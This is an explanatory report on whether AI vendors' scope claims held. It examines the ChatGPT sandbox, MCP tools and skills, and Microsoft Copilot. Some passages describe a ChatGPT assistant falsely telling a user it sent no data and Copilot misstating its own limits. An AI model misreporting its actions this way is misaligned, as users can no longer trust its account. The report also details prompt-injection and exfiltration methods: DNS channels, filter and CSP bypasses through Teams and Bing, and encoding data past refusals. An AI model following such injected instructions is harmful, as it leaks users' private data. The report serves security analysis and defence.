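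Before a program can contact a website by name, it has to look up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System, or DNS. Servers pass the query along until it reaches one that can answer for that name, and that server may belong to whoever registered the name. A lookup can therefore send information to an outsider in the name itself. Security engineers have long known this.

OpenAI had blocked direct connections from the sandbox but still allowed domain name lookups. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that these lookups could be used to send out the contents of a conversation. The replies could also carry commands back in, which let the researchers operate the sandbox from outside. Those commands did not pass through the model, so its safety training did not apply to them.

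The attack required the victim either to paste a stranger's prompt into ChatGPT, as people do with "productivity" prompts they find online, or to open a GPT that already contained the instructions. In Check Point's demonstration, the GPT acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results with a name on them, described some symptoms, and received a normal-looking assessment. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment.

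ChatGPT never asked for approval. The dialog that protects users of Actions appears when ChatGPT calls an outside service, and a name lookup didn't trigger it because nobody had classed lookups as a way of sharing data. OpenAI checked only the ways of sending data out that it had thought of, which is a failure of complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system should check every access.

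OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. Check Point saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Check Point has a commercial interest in the story, since its blog post recommends its own products as an extra layer of protection, but OpenAI's confirmation makes the finding hard to doubt. Check Point does not say how long the lookups had been open, so the 2023 claim might have been false for a few months or from the first day.

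#### What ChatGPT told the user

During the doctor demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location, but the data was already on the researchers' server.

Check Point attributes the false answer to an error rather than a lie. The model treated the sandbox as having no way out, so it didn't identify the code as transferring data. Its answer repeated OpenAI's incorrect description of the sandbox. The GPT's hidden instructions may also have influenced the answer. Either way, the user asked a sensible question, had only the model to rely on for the answer, and received a false reassurance.

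A model's statements about its own actions can be wrong for the same reasons as any other text it generates. Records made by the surrounding software are better evidence. Willison recommends checking ChatGPT's activity panel, because a false claim that a command was run can appear in the chat, but ChatGPT can't fake the panel's log. But a log of commands helps only readers who can recognize when a command sends data out.

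#### A shared clipboard

On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research published a second finding, "The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox" by Alexey Bukhteyev, about the internal server that supplied software packages.

Each ChatGPT account had its own sandbox, and the sandboxes could not communicate directly with one another. But they could all reach the package server, where they could attach notes to stored items and read notes that other sandboxes had attached. In the researchers' test, quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a note written from one account was "fully readable from a different account's container moments later".

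An attacker could leave a task on the server and collect the result there. As with the name lookups, the victim first had to paste a prompt, open a shared conversation or use a GPT that contained the attacker's instructions. After one ordinary message from the victim, ChatGPT answered and, in the same turn, fetched the hidden task, carried it out with the victim's permissions and left the result on the server. In the demonstration, the task was to read mail from the victim's connected Gmail account. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign was a label beside the reply, which appeared in the record after ChatGPT had already read the mail.

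The damage depended on which apps the victim had connected. If there were none, the attacker could get the conversation and its files. In 2023 the sandbox was used for calculations and charts, and it had access to far less.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the package server out of service. Check Point says it demonstrated this weakness before the events that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that both cases trace back to the same internal service.

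A new permission had made the 2023 description wrong, as had happened with the compiler in Hardy's story. Willison had found the package feature, and the name of the server behind it, more than seven months before Check Point published. Anyone comparing his notes with the 2023 description could have seen that the sandbox had gained a connection, but not that the connection led to other people's accounts.

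### Verdicts

| Claim from March 2023 | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing is limited to GET requests and so to retrieval | Held only literally | A request for a page can deliver private data in the address |
| Plugins act on a user's explicit request | Failed | Text on web pages triggered plugins, and one plugin posted to GitHub apparently by accident |
| The retrieval plugin has no external effects | Held only literally | The search changes nothing, but its results can leave through other plugins |
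| Sandboxed code has no internet access | Failed | Name lookups carried data out and commands in |

OpenAI deserves some credit on the first claim, because the attacks worked without making its browser submit a form, and the phrase "does not eliminate" was accurate. A reader who knew how web addresses work could have guessed the remaining risk, but most users could not have, and OpenAI did not explain it to them in plain language until 2026.

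The second verdict is the firmest. The claim was about plugins in general, OpenAI had approved WebPilot, Zapier and Chat with Code, and ChatGPT itself treated a web page's instructions as the user's. The verdict stands even though other companies made these plugins and they were still in a test phase.

The sandbox is the hardest limit to judge, because the answer depends on whether it ruled out all internet access or only direct requests. In 2023 OpenAI claimed to prevent "external internet access". Two-way communication with an outside server contradicts that claim, even if the communication is indirect. According to Check Point Research, by 2026 OpenAI was describing an environment that could not make *direct* outbound requests. That narrower claim was true throughout, even while one customer's mail was passing to another through the package server, because nothing had to leave OpenAI's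 network.

The original claim no longer covers everything that might be called ChatGPT's sandbox. In July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a version for subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Its code environment has internet access by design, while ordinary ChatGPT's still blocks outbound connections, according to a summary of Willison's tests by news.baeke.info (2026).

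## Do plugins, skills and tool servers do what their descriptions say?

A model chooses a tool by the developer's description because it can't see the code. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella and a connected tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, the model will very likely call that tool.

On one real MCP server, that call would have fetched exchange rates. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this case and several more worrying ones in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. One developer described a trading tool as prompting the user for explicit approval before any order, but the code submitted orders immediately. Another developer wrote "Convert local PDF file to Markdown" for a tool whose code uploads the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues count this as a false promise of local processing, though "local" might only mean that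 the file starts on the user's computer. Either way, the user would want to know about the upload.

Descriptions of plugins, skills and tool servers make scope claims about approval and data. The assistant's vendor didn't write these descriptions, and the MCP standard has no built-in way to verify them.

### Undisclosed data collection

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) is an early large study of GPT Actions, the successors to ChatGPT's plugins. The researchers gathered 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions inside them in May 2024, so their results are now dated. They compared each Action's specification, which lists the data it requests from the model, with its privacy policy, which OpenAI required, but did not examine its code.

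A language model sorted the requested data into 145 types, such as email addresses and search queries. It then labeled each policy's disclosure of each type as clear, vague, omitted, ambiguous (the policy contradicts itself) or incorrect (the policy denies the collection). Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed everything they collected. The paper's summary says they did so "clearly", but the results section also counts vague disclosures, and one Action that passed had 20 of these and no clear ones.

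In another respect, the 5.8% understates how much the Actions disclosed. Nearly half of them disclosed more than half of what they collected, and the checker often reported omissions that weren't there. For example, it missed one disclosure because the policy said "sex" where the Action asked for "gender". Two reviewers examined its labels for 625 data items and found a precision of 86.57% (the share of reported problems that were real), a recall of 98.77% (the share of real problems that it reported) and an overall accuracy of 87.44%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the checker objected to about half of the disclosures that were in order. A single wrong objection was enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%, so the true share was probably much higher.

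Some policies were obviously inadequate. Of those that appeared for at least four different Actions, 27% were empty, a third belonged to other services such as GitHub or Google, and a few contained only a tracking pixel.

Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes, contained two Actions. One looked up recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other was for advertising and received the user's entire request, including health details. Users would not have expected this from the GPT's stated purpose. They could not rely on OpenAI's rules either. OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and API keys, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions included one that asked for security credentials.

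### Descriptions compared with code

Shi and colleagues had the source code of the tools, so they could check descriptions against it directly. They call a tool inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed).

Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. The function has to match the description exactly, but the effects only have to be among those the developer declared. A tool can therefore still meet this definition if its developer declared an effect that never happens.

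The paper divides inconsistency into seven types and illustrates them with a tool for finding files:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only |
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name." | Also searches cloud storage |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the file |
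| Ambiguous function | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name." | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared change | "Search local files by name." | Also loosens the folder's access permissions |
| Undeclared data leak | "Search local files by name." | Also uploads the search to a remote server |

The sample consisted of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. For each tool, a program called DCIChecker collected the description, the main function and its helper functions. It then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code were consistent and, separately, whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers conflicted, DCIChecker prompted the model again to weigh the reasons for each.

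Asking the model about both consistency and inconsistency made a large difference. When asked only about consistency, it missed more than half of the real mismatches in a hand-checked sample. When asked only about inconsistency, it missed none, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. If a model audits tools using a single question, the results may mostly reflect how that question was phrased.

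DCIChecker found 1,907 tools that were inconsistent with their descriptions, or 9.93% of the sample. The share is 11.20% if we exclude the 2,170 tools that had no description. Many of their developers perhaps didn't realize that the Python software takes the description from a comment in the code.

People then checked 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. They found that 8 of the flagged tools were in fact consistent and 5 of the cleared tools were not. Errors among the cleared tools affect the total more, because the program cleared about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Applied to the whole sample, these rates give roughly 76 false alarms and 380 missed cases, which would put the true number of inconsistent tools near 2,200, or 13% of the tools with descriptions. Five missed cases are too few for a precise correction, but the published figure is more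 likely to be too low than too high.

Not all of these mismatches are dangerous. The most common type is overclaiming (35.4% of cases), and a tool that does less than its description promises is usually just a nuisance. The missing approval prompt, which Shi and colleagues classify partly as overclaiming, is an exception. Undeclared side effects account for 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, which is one in 40 of the whole sample. More tools may have such effects, because the paper counts each case only under its main type.

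Existing security scanners found few of the mismatches. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, raised a serious alert for 50 of the 197 that people had confirmed, and another scanner, MCP-Shield, flagged 21. The comparison favors DCIChecker because it had flagged 192 of the 197 before anyone confirmed them. The other scanners are also designed to detect attacks or unsafe code, not descriptions that are merely wrong.

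### Why only a third of servers are affected

Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. This is fewer than one would expect if the errors were spread at random. The average server has about 8.7 tools. If each tool had an independent 9.93% chance of being inconsistent, the chance that a server of average size had at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0993)^8.7 ≈ 0.60.

So about 60% of servers should have been affected.

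Part of the gap comes from differences in how many tools servers have. If half of the servers had one tool each and the other half had about 16, the average would be unchanged, but the expected share would fall to 46%, because many errors would occur in large servers that already had another error.

The rest is probably real clustering. About 8% of the servers (183) contained 1,150 of the 1,907 inconsistent tools, an average of more than six each. At the overall error rate, a server would need about 63 tools, seven times the average number, to have that many by chance.

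Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on the same server share templates and the habits of one developer. As evidence, they report that on servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the share can't be below 50% on a server with two inconsistent tools. The explanation is still plausible, and someone who finds one false description on a server has good reason to distrust the others there.

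### Actions the task did not need

An accurate description can still cover far more than a user asked for. *SkillScope*, by Wu and colleagues (at Sun Yat-sen University, not the team that studied GPT Actions), checks skills against the user's request instead of the skills' descriptions. It counts a risky action as a violation of least privilege if the request did not authorize it or the task succeeds without it.

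One of its examples is a skill named "deep-work", which is supposed to record periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer and draw a heatmap of them. If the user asks for the graph of the last seven days, the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history for sending. The user authorized none of this, and the graph doesn't require it.

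To test such cases, SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code and picks out those that look suspicious. For each one, it writes requests that should lead the agent to take that action, then runs the skill twice in isolation, once as published and once with the action disabled. A language model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

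Failing either test is enough. If necessity were the only test, a publisher could get around it by writing "deep-work" so that the heatmap appeared only after the upload. Disabling the upload would then break the skill, so the upload would pass as necessary.

Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. SkillScope found violations in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. In 5,092 of those, more than three quarters, the violation was only in the written instructions, so a scan of the code would have missed it.

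Checks of this figure's accuracy gave conflicting results. In a test on 200 skills that people had labeled, SkillScope missed 5 of the 100 with violations and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 without. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged around 3,700 harmless skills across the marketplaces, more than half of all the skills it flagged. But when people audited 300 of the flagged skills, they upheld about 94% of the flags.

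The test set may have been unusually hard, because the researchers chose it to cover many kinds of risky operation. The auditors may also have been too lenient, since they saw SkillScope's own explanation of each case. The true number of violations could plausibly be half the published number.

This 9.6% is close to the 9.93% for MCP tools only by coincidence. A skill whose publisher discloses that it uploads every report would pass a comparison of its description with its code, but would fail SkillScope's test whenever the user wanted only a local report.

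#### Repairing the skills

The simplest repair is to delete the offending actions. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the agent could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that is excessive for one request may be needed for another. SkillScope instead adds a condition to each action. For example, the agent should send the report only if the user asked it to.

With these conditions in place, the agent completed all 249 tasks. The number of skills with violations fell from 95 to 13, and individual violations fell from 472 to 54, a drop of 88.56%. The reductions were similar in four commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae), ranging from 86% to 90%. SkillScope appears to have generated the 249 tasks while analyzing the same skills, so the agent might have more trouble with requests that SkillScope did not anticipate.

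Some violations remained because the agent overlooked the condition among the skill's other instructions. This is predictable, because the conditions are also written instructions in the skill's file.

### Descriptions that attack the model

Neither study depended on knowing what the developer intended. Many mismatches are innocent, such as when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description. Sometimes the cause is unclear even from the code. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was supposed only to repeat a message but also returned a secret key from the server's settings, which could be a leftover from testing or a trap.

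Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) demonstrated tool poisoning, an attack in which a developer deliberately hides instructions to the model inside a tool's description. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the hostile text arrives with the tool itself, before the assistant has opened any web page or email.

The company tested the attack on Cursor with a tool for adding two numbers. Cursor showed the user only a short name for the tool, but the model received the full description, followed the instructions hidden in it and sent private files containing login keys. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show everything the model was about to send, so the user could not have seen the keys there.

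The tool did add the numbers. The harm comes from the model reading the description, so comparing the description with the code might reveal few problems. Shi and colleagues therefore treat tool poisoning as a separate problem, although a developer can combine it with a false description.

Invariant Labs described two ways to make the attack harder to notice:

- A developer can publish a harmless description, wait for users to approve the tool, and then change the description.
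- A description on one server can change how the model uses a tool on another. In the company's test, a poisoned description caused Cursor to send all email to the attacker through a trusted server's mail tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. The model never had to call the poisoned tool.

The email test undermines the assumption that a tool's description affects only that tool. The mail tool's description was accurate, and its developer had done nothing wrong. Willison saw such attacks as another case of the confused deputy problem.

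Invariant Labs recommended that applications show users the full descriptions and use a checksum, a short code computed from a text, to detect when a description changes. This would expose the first trick. But if a tool runs on somebody else's server, the developer can change what it does without changing its description, and the checksum won't detect that. Invariant Labs sells security tools for agents, and these were its own demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

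### Malicious skills in a marketplace

Real attacks came in early 2026 through ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend an AI agent named OpenClaw. People connect OpenClaw to their email, calendars and messages, which a malicious skill can then reach. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (12%) to be malicious, attributing 335 of those to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). By February 16 Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%.

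Most of these skills were disguised as useful tools, such as a video summarizer or a cryptocurrency tracker, and their instructions told the user to first install a program that stole passwords and other private data. Six skills worked differently. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider. Two others appeared to contain working code for searching a prediction market, but a hidden line gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. Trying out such a skill would not have exposed the attack, because the search could work as described. Koi also found fake security scanners among the skills added later.

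ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after the team reported them. Palo Alto Networks recommends Koi's product alongside its own in the report, so these two sources share a commercial interest.

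One of the five, "money-radar", was presented as an adviser that compared banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website and always use the referral links on that list, which earned the publisher money. The user received what looked like impartial advice. The skill contained no conventional malware, and a malware scanner has little to find in it because reading a list and recommending a product are normal for an adviser.

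Any count of bad skills depends heavily on the detector, as results from OpenClaw showed after it added a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA in June 2026. IT Brief UK reports that across 67,453 skills, NVIDIA's scanner raised concerns about 32,856, nearly half. All three scanners then in use agreed on only 468, or 0.69% of the total. About 82% of the positive findings came from just one scanner. OpenClaw says this is because each scanner looks for a different kind of risk. That may be right, but many false alarms would produce the same pattern. Findings from NVIDIA's scanner are advisory and don't block a skill by themselves.

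Every published skill now also comes with a "Skill Card" that lists who published it, what it can do and what the scan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information and that it is "not taken from the publisher's self-description". This is better than asking users to trust the publisher, but a card can cover only the files that ClawHub has checked. The publisher of "money-radar", for example, kept the product list on an outside website and could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill.

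## Did assistants that read mail and files keep data where vendors said?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for organizations that keep their email, calendars, chats and documents with Microsoft. Microsoft makes the assistant, stores the data and writes the description, so customers don't have to rely on an unknown developer's account. Microsoft's central claim, as worded in its 2024 documentation, is that Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". Guidance that Microsoft updated on August 18, 2026 still makes this claim, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

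Microsoft also wrote on the 2024 page that prompts, the data Copilot retrieves for them and its responses "remain within the Microsoft 365 service boundary", roughly the systems that run Microsoft's business services. It listed two exceptions. Data may leave when a customer uses plugins, and Copilot sends Bing a short query when it searches the web. In Microsoft's example, a user considering buying a company called Fabrikam asks for a summary of its finances. Copilot sends Bing the words "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" but not the sentence about buying it, and Microsoft removes the identity of the user and their employer.

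### How Copilot retrieves mail and documents

When someone types a question, Copilot searches the organization's data through Microsoft Graph, the interface to its mail, files and chats. It adds what it finds to the question, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the combined text to a language model. The model's answer then goes back to the user's app.

The search runs under the user's own identity. Microsoft's security page describes the results as "security trimmed", meaning that anything the user may not open is removed before it reaches the model. Ordinary code does this check, using the same permissions as the rest of Microsoft 365. None of the attacks described below got Copilot to fetch a document that its user could not have opened.

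But suppose a finance manager asks Copilot about next year's budget. The search might return the budget itself, a few messages from colleagues and an email from a stranger. The manager is allowed to open all of these, so the permission rule lets them through. The rule doesn't distinguish text the model should only read, like the stranger's email, from the manager's question, which it should act on. It also stops applying once the search is finished. If the model's answer includes a picture whose address contains the budget figures, the manager's browser will send those figures to whoever runs the picture's server, without anyone having broken the rule.

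Microsoft says the rule protects data even during an attack, because an attacker who manipulates Copilot can reach only what its user could open. This limits the damage, but a senior employee may be able to open most of the company's secrets. Employees can also often open more than they should, and the same page recommends tools that help administrators find overly permissive sharing links.

### EchoLeak

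In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found they could steal data from Copilot by sending its user a single email. They reported the flaw to Microsoft and made it public in June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyzed the attack from public material and did not reproduce it.

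"Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open the email or click anything, but they still had to ask Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to. Aim made this likely by covering many common office subjects in one long message.

The email then had to get past four safeguards.

Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model. Aim's email was worded as a request to its recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the classifier did not flag it. Ravia points out that few good examples of real injections exist for training such a classifier. A deeper problem is that a request to an assistant can be worded exactly like a request to a colleague.

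The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation the model uses to format its text, allows several ways to write a link, and the filter recognized only the most common one. The data could therefore leave if the user clicked the link.

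Aim had the model produce an image instead of a link, because browsers load images without a click. The link filter had the same gap for images, but another safeguard initially worked. Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, and the browser refused to contact a server that was not on it.

The list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them, part of the Teams chat program, would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted Aim's server with the stolen data in the address. Aim had earlier found a similar service in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, but using it required the victim to accept an invitation.

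Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have alerted the victim to the strange email. But the email included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

Two of these safeguards, the link filter and the Content Security Policy, were ordinary code, and they failed because their rules were incomplete. The filter listed forbidden kinds of links and missed some, which is the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions. The policy listed what was permitted, which is safer, but it controlled only which services the browser could contact directly, not what those services did next.

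Aim did not have to defeat the permission rule, so "only surfaces" remained literally true. The claim about the service boundary did not hold, because the user's data reached an outside server without a customer's plugin or a web search. Microsoft did not word that claim as applying only to normal operation, though one could read it as never meant to cover attacks. In its official summary, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft said the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale.

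Reddy and Gujral write that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, saw it as an extended version of leaks already found in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta. He is right about the mechanism, which resembles Rehberger's demonstrations from 2023. EchoLeak was newer in that the victim did not have to direct the assistant to a hostile page, since anyone who knew the victim's email address could put text where Copilot might find it.

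#### LLM scope violation

Aim called its technique an "LLM scope violation". Ravia says this happens when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the organization, and the trusted data was everything Copilot had retrieved from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

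Ravia argues for a new name because "prompt injection" is too broad a term to guide the design of defences. An older example is the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once it had a name, engineers could develop a defence specific to it. Aim also had a commercial reason to name the problem, since it was offering a product that guards against scope violations.

The term is useful because it draws attention to where hostile text comes from rather than how it is worded. A classifier checks for text that sounds like an attack, and Aim's email didn't sound like one. A system that tracked the source of each piece of text could detect that an outsider's email was determining what happened to internal files.

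Ordinary work often looks the same, though. If a customer emails to ask about an order and an employee has Copilot draft a reply, the customer's email has to determine which internal records Copilot looks up. The definition deals with this by requiring the user's explicit consent, but deciding what the employee consented to by asking for a draft is as hard as deciding what "it does what you ask" means.

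Reddy and Gujral suggest a stricter rule, under which Copilot would answer only from internal sources unless the user asked it to include outside mail. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but their own table of defences marks this measure as failing against the zero-click leak. The table is theoretical, because they ran no experiments. The rule would also exclude outside mail by default, even though it contains much of what people need to know.

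### What recurred after the fixes

A month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) said it designs its systems so that an indirect prompt injection does no harm even if it succeeds, rather than relying on blocking every one. It does this partly by using ordinary code to block known ways of sending data out. Microsoft also said that after each report it looks beyond the specific flaw "to protect against the general class of issues, including variants".

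#### Reprompt

In January 2026, the security company Varonis published *Reprompt*, which describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. *Reprompt* explains that a link to Copilot could contain a question, which Copilot answered as soon as the page opened, as if the user had typed it. The victim only had to click the link, which led to a real Microsoft site.

EchoLeak's instructions arrived in a retrieved email, while Reprompt's arrived in the user's prompt. One of the defences Microsoft described in 2025 marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. This would not have helped against Reprompt, because Copilot did not treat the text as coming from outside.

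Copilot checked the web addresses it was about to fetch and removed sensitive data from them. But it did this only for the first request. When Varonis had Copilot repeat a request, the second one went through unchanged. Varonis guesses that Microsoft had limited the check to save time. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions based on the data it had just received. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the page. In the published demonstration, the server requested details such as the user's location and a summary of their last conversation.

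Microsoft patched the flaw, and Varonis wrote that businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot were "not affected".

#### SearchLeak

Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that the same technique worked on those businesses. Copilot's enterprise search page also accepted a question from a link and followed any instructions in it. Varonis was surprised because it had expected the business version to be better protected. Its January statement may have been correct about the specific attack, but if the underlying weakness already existed, the statement would have given business customers the wrong idea about it.

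Two of Copilot's protections should have stopped the data from leaving:

- Copilot converted any web code in its answers into harmless plain text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it had already loaded the image by the time Copilot made the code harmless.
- The Content Security Policy still restricted where images could come from. It allowed Bing, which has a feature for searching by image that fetches whatever address it receives. Bing therefore passed the data on, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

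The second gap is hard to excuse. Aim's report on EchoLeak had included the full list of permitted sites a year earlier, and Bing was on it. One permitted service had already turned out to forward requests, so there was good reason to check the others for the same problem. Varonis now recommends this check to everyone who maintains such a list.

In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and sent out its subject line, and subject lines sometimes contain login codes. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached data such as calendar entries, salary information and acquisition plans. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though it scored only 6.5 on the standard scale.

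#### CoSnitch

A third finding, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), came out on August 18 and again concerned the consumer version of Copilot. According to Varonis, an ordinary link now only filled in the question and the user had to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link could make Copilot run the question automatically. The question could also draw on Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password.

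The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot by repeatedly asking why a question could not run by itself. One of its explanations included the setting's name and how Microsoft had disabled it. The setting worked when they tried it, so Copilot's answer about its own limits was wrong, as was ChatGPT's assurance in Check Point's demonstration that it had not sent a patient's data anywhere.

When Microsoft patched Reprompt, it already knew of CoSnitch, a second way to make links run questions, because Varonis had reported it in December 2025. Microsoft left CoSnitch open for about eight months.

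Microsoft's search for variants may work better than these cases suggest, because outsiders have nothing to publish when it succeeds, so the public record contains only the failures. Microsoft also has a better history with image leaks than most vendors. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger recalls that Microsoft was the first to acknowledge and address them, in 2023. But the same weaknesses kept appearing in new places, and Rehberger's post is about another Copilot flaw from 2026.

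### A labelling fault with no attacker

Organizations can restrict Copilot beyond the permission rule by attaching a label such as "Confidential" to emails and files and setting a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In its 2025 post, Microsoft named these controls among its defences against prompt injection.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the policy should work. The author sent a confidential email about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents.

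On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot was summarizing labelled emails despite policies meant to prevent this. In notice CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have worked normally. By February 10, Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

The user asked an ordinary question, and software that should have withheld certain emails passed them to the model. No one had tricked the model, so even one with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have produced the same summaries. Office 365 IT Pros asks how Microsoft tests its software, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential mail.

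Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see", in a statement published in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. Nothing in the public record contradicts this. Microsoft also pointed out that the users had written the emails themselves.

In this reply, however, Microsoft defended a claim that customers were not disputing. Organizations set DLP policies for Copilot because some material is suitable for employees to read but not for Copilot to process. They may worry, for example, that a summary will end up in a document for someone else. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot "is designed to exclude protected content" and had not done so. Its statement that data protection policies "remained intact" is true only in the sense that the settings were still there. The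 "only surfaces" claim held in this case, but Copilot did not respect labels as promised.

The practical harm was probably small for most users, who already knew what they had written. Office 365 IT Pros considers drafts less important for this reason, but says Copilot should still follow the policy. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that messages in Sent Items presumably included the threads they replied to, and so other people's words. The fault also weakened a backup protection against attacks on Copilot. An attacker using a method like EchoLeak in those weeks could have reached labelled mail in the two folders.

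### ShadowLeak and ChatGPT

Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature launched in February 2025, spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it search both the web and their Gmail. *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company Radware used this combined access to steal data with one email.

An email contained instructions in text that a person would not notice, such as white letters on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent read this email along with a genuine one from a human resources department. It then opened a URL that pointed to Radware's server and contained an employee's name and home address.

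Deep Research identified Radware's first attempts as malicious and refused. Radware then wrote in the email that the agent had full authorization. The agent sometimes tried to open the address, but it would not put personal details in it. The final version of the email instructed the agent to encode the details first, on the pretext of security, and the software that made the request no longer recognized them as personal data. Radware reports that this worked every time in repeated tests. The refusals had depended on how the model interpreted the task and on what the data looked like, and the email could influence both.

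In the Copilot attacks that used images, the data left through the user's browser, so a Content Security Policy had a chance to stop it. Deep Research opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the request. The user saw nothing. ChatGPT had a check on images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on which addresses the agent could open.

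OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them. In September, Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that ChatGPT could still leak data under this restriction. The attacker supplies a set of complete addresses, and which ones ChatGPT opens, and in what order, encodes the stolen information. OpenAI fixed this in December. A month later, it described its current rule, which relies on its crawler's list of public addresses.

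Radware found a similar gap in ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from using memory after it had used connected accounts in the same conversation, because hostile instructions in an email could otherwise have become permanent. But it had not blocked ChatGPT from using memory first and connected accounts afterwards. A hostile file could therefore put instructions into memory that would make ChatGPT access the user's email in later conversations.

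### Evidence of real attacks

No one has publicly identified a victim of any of these attacks.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | What is known about real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | August 2025 | Radware saw none |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | Varonis mentions none |
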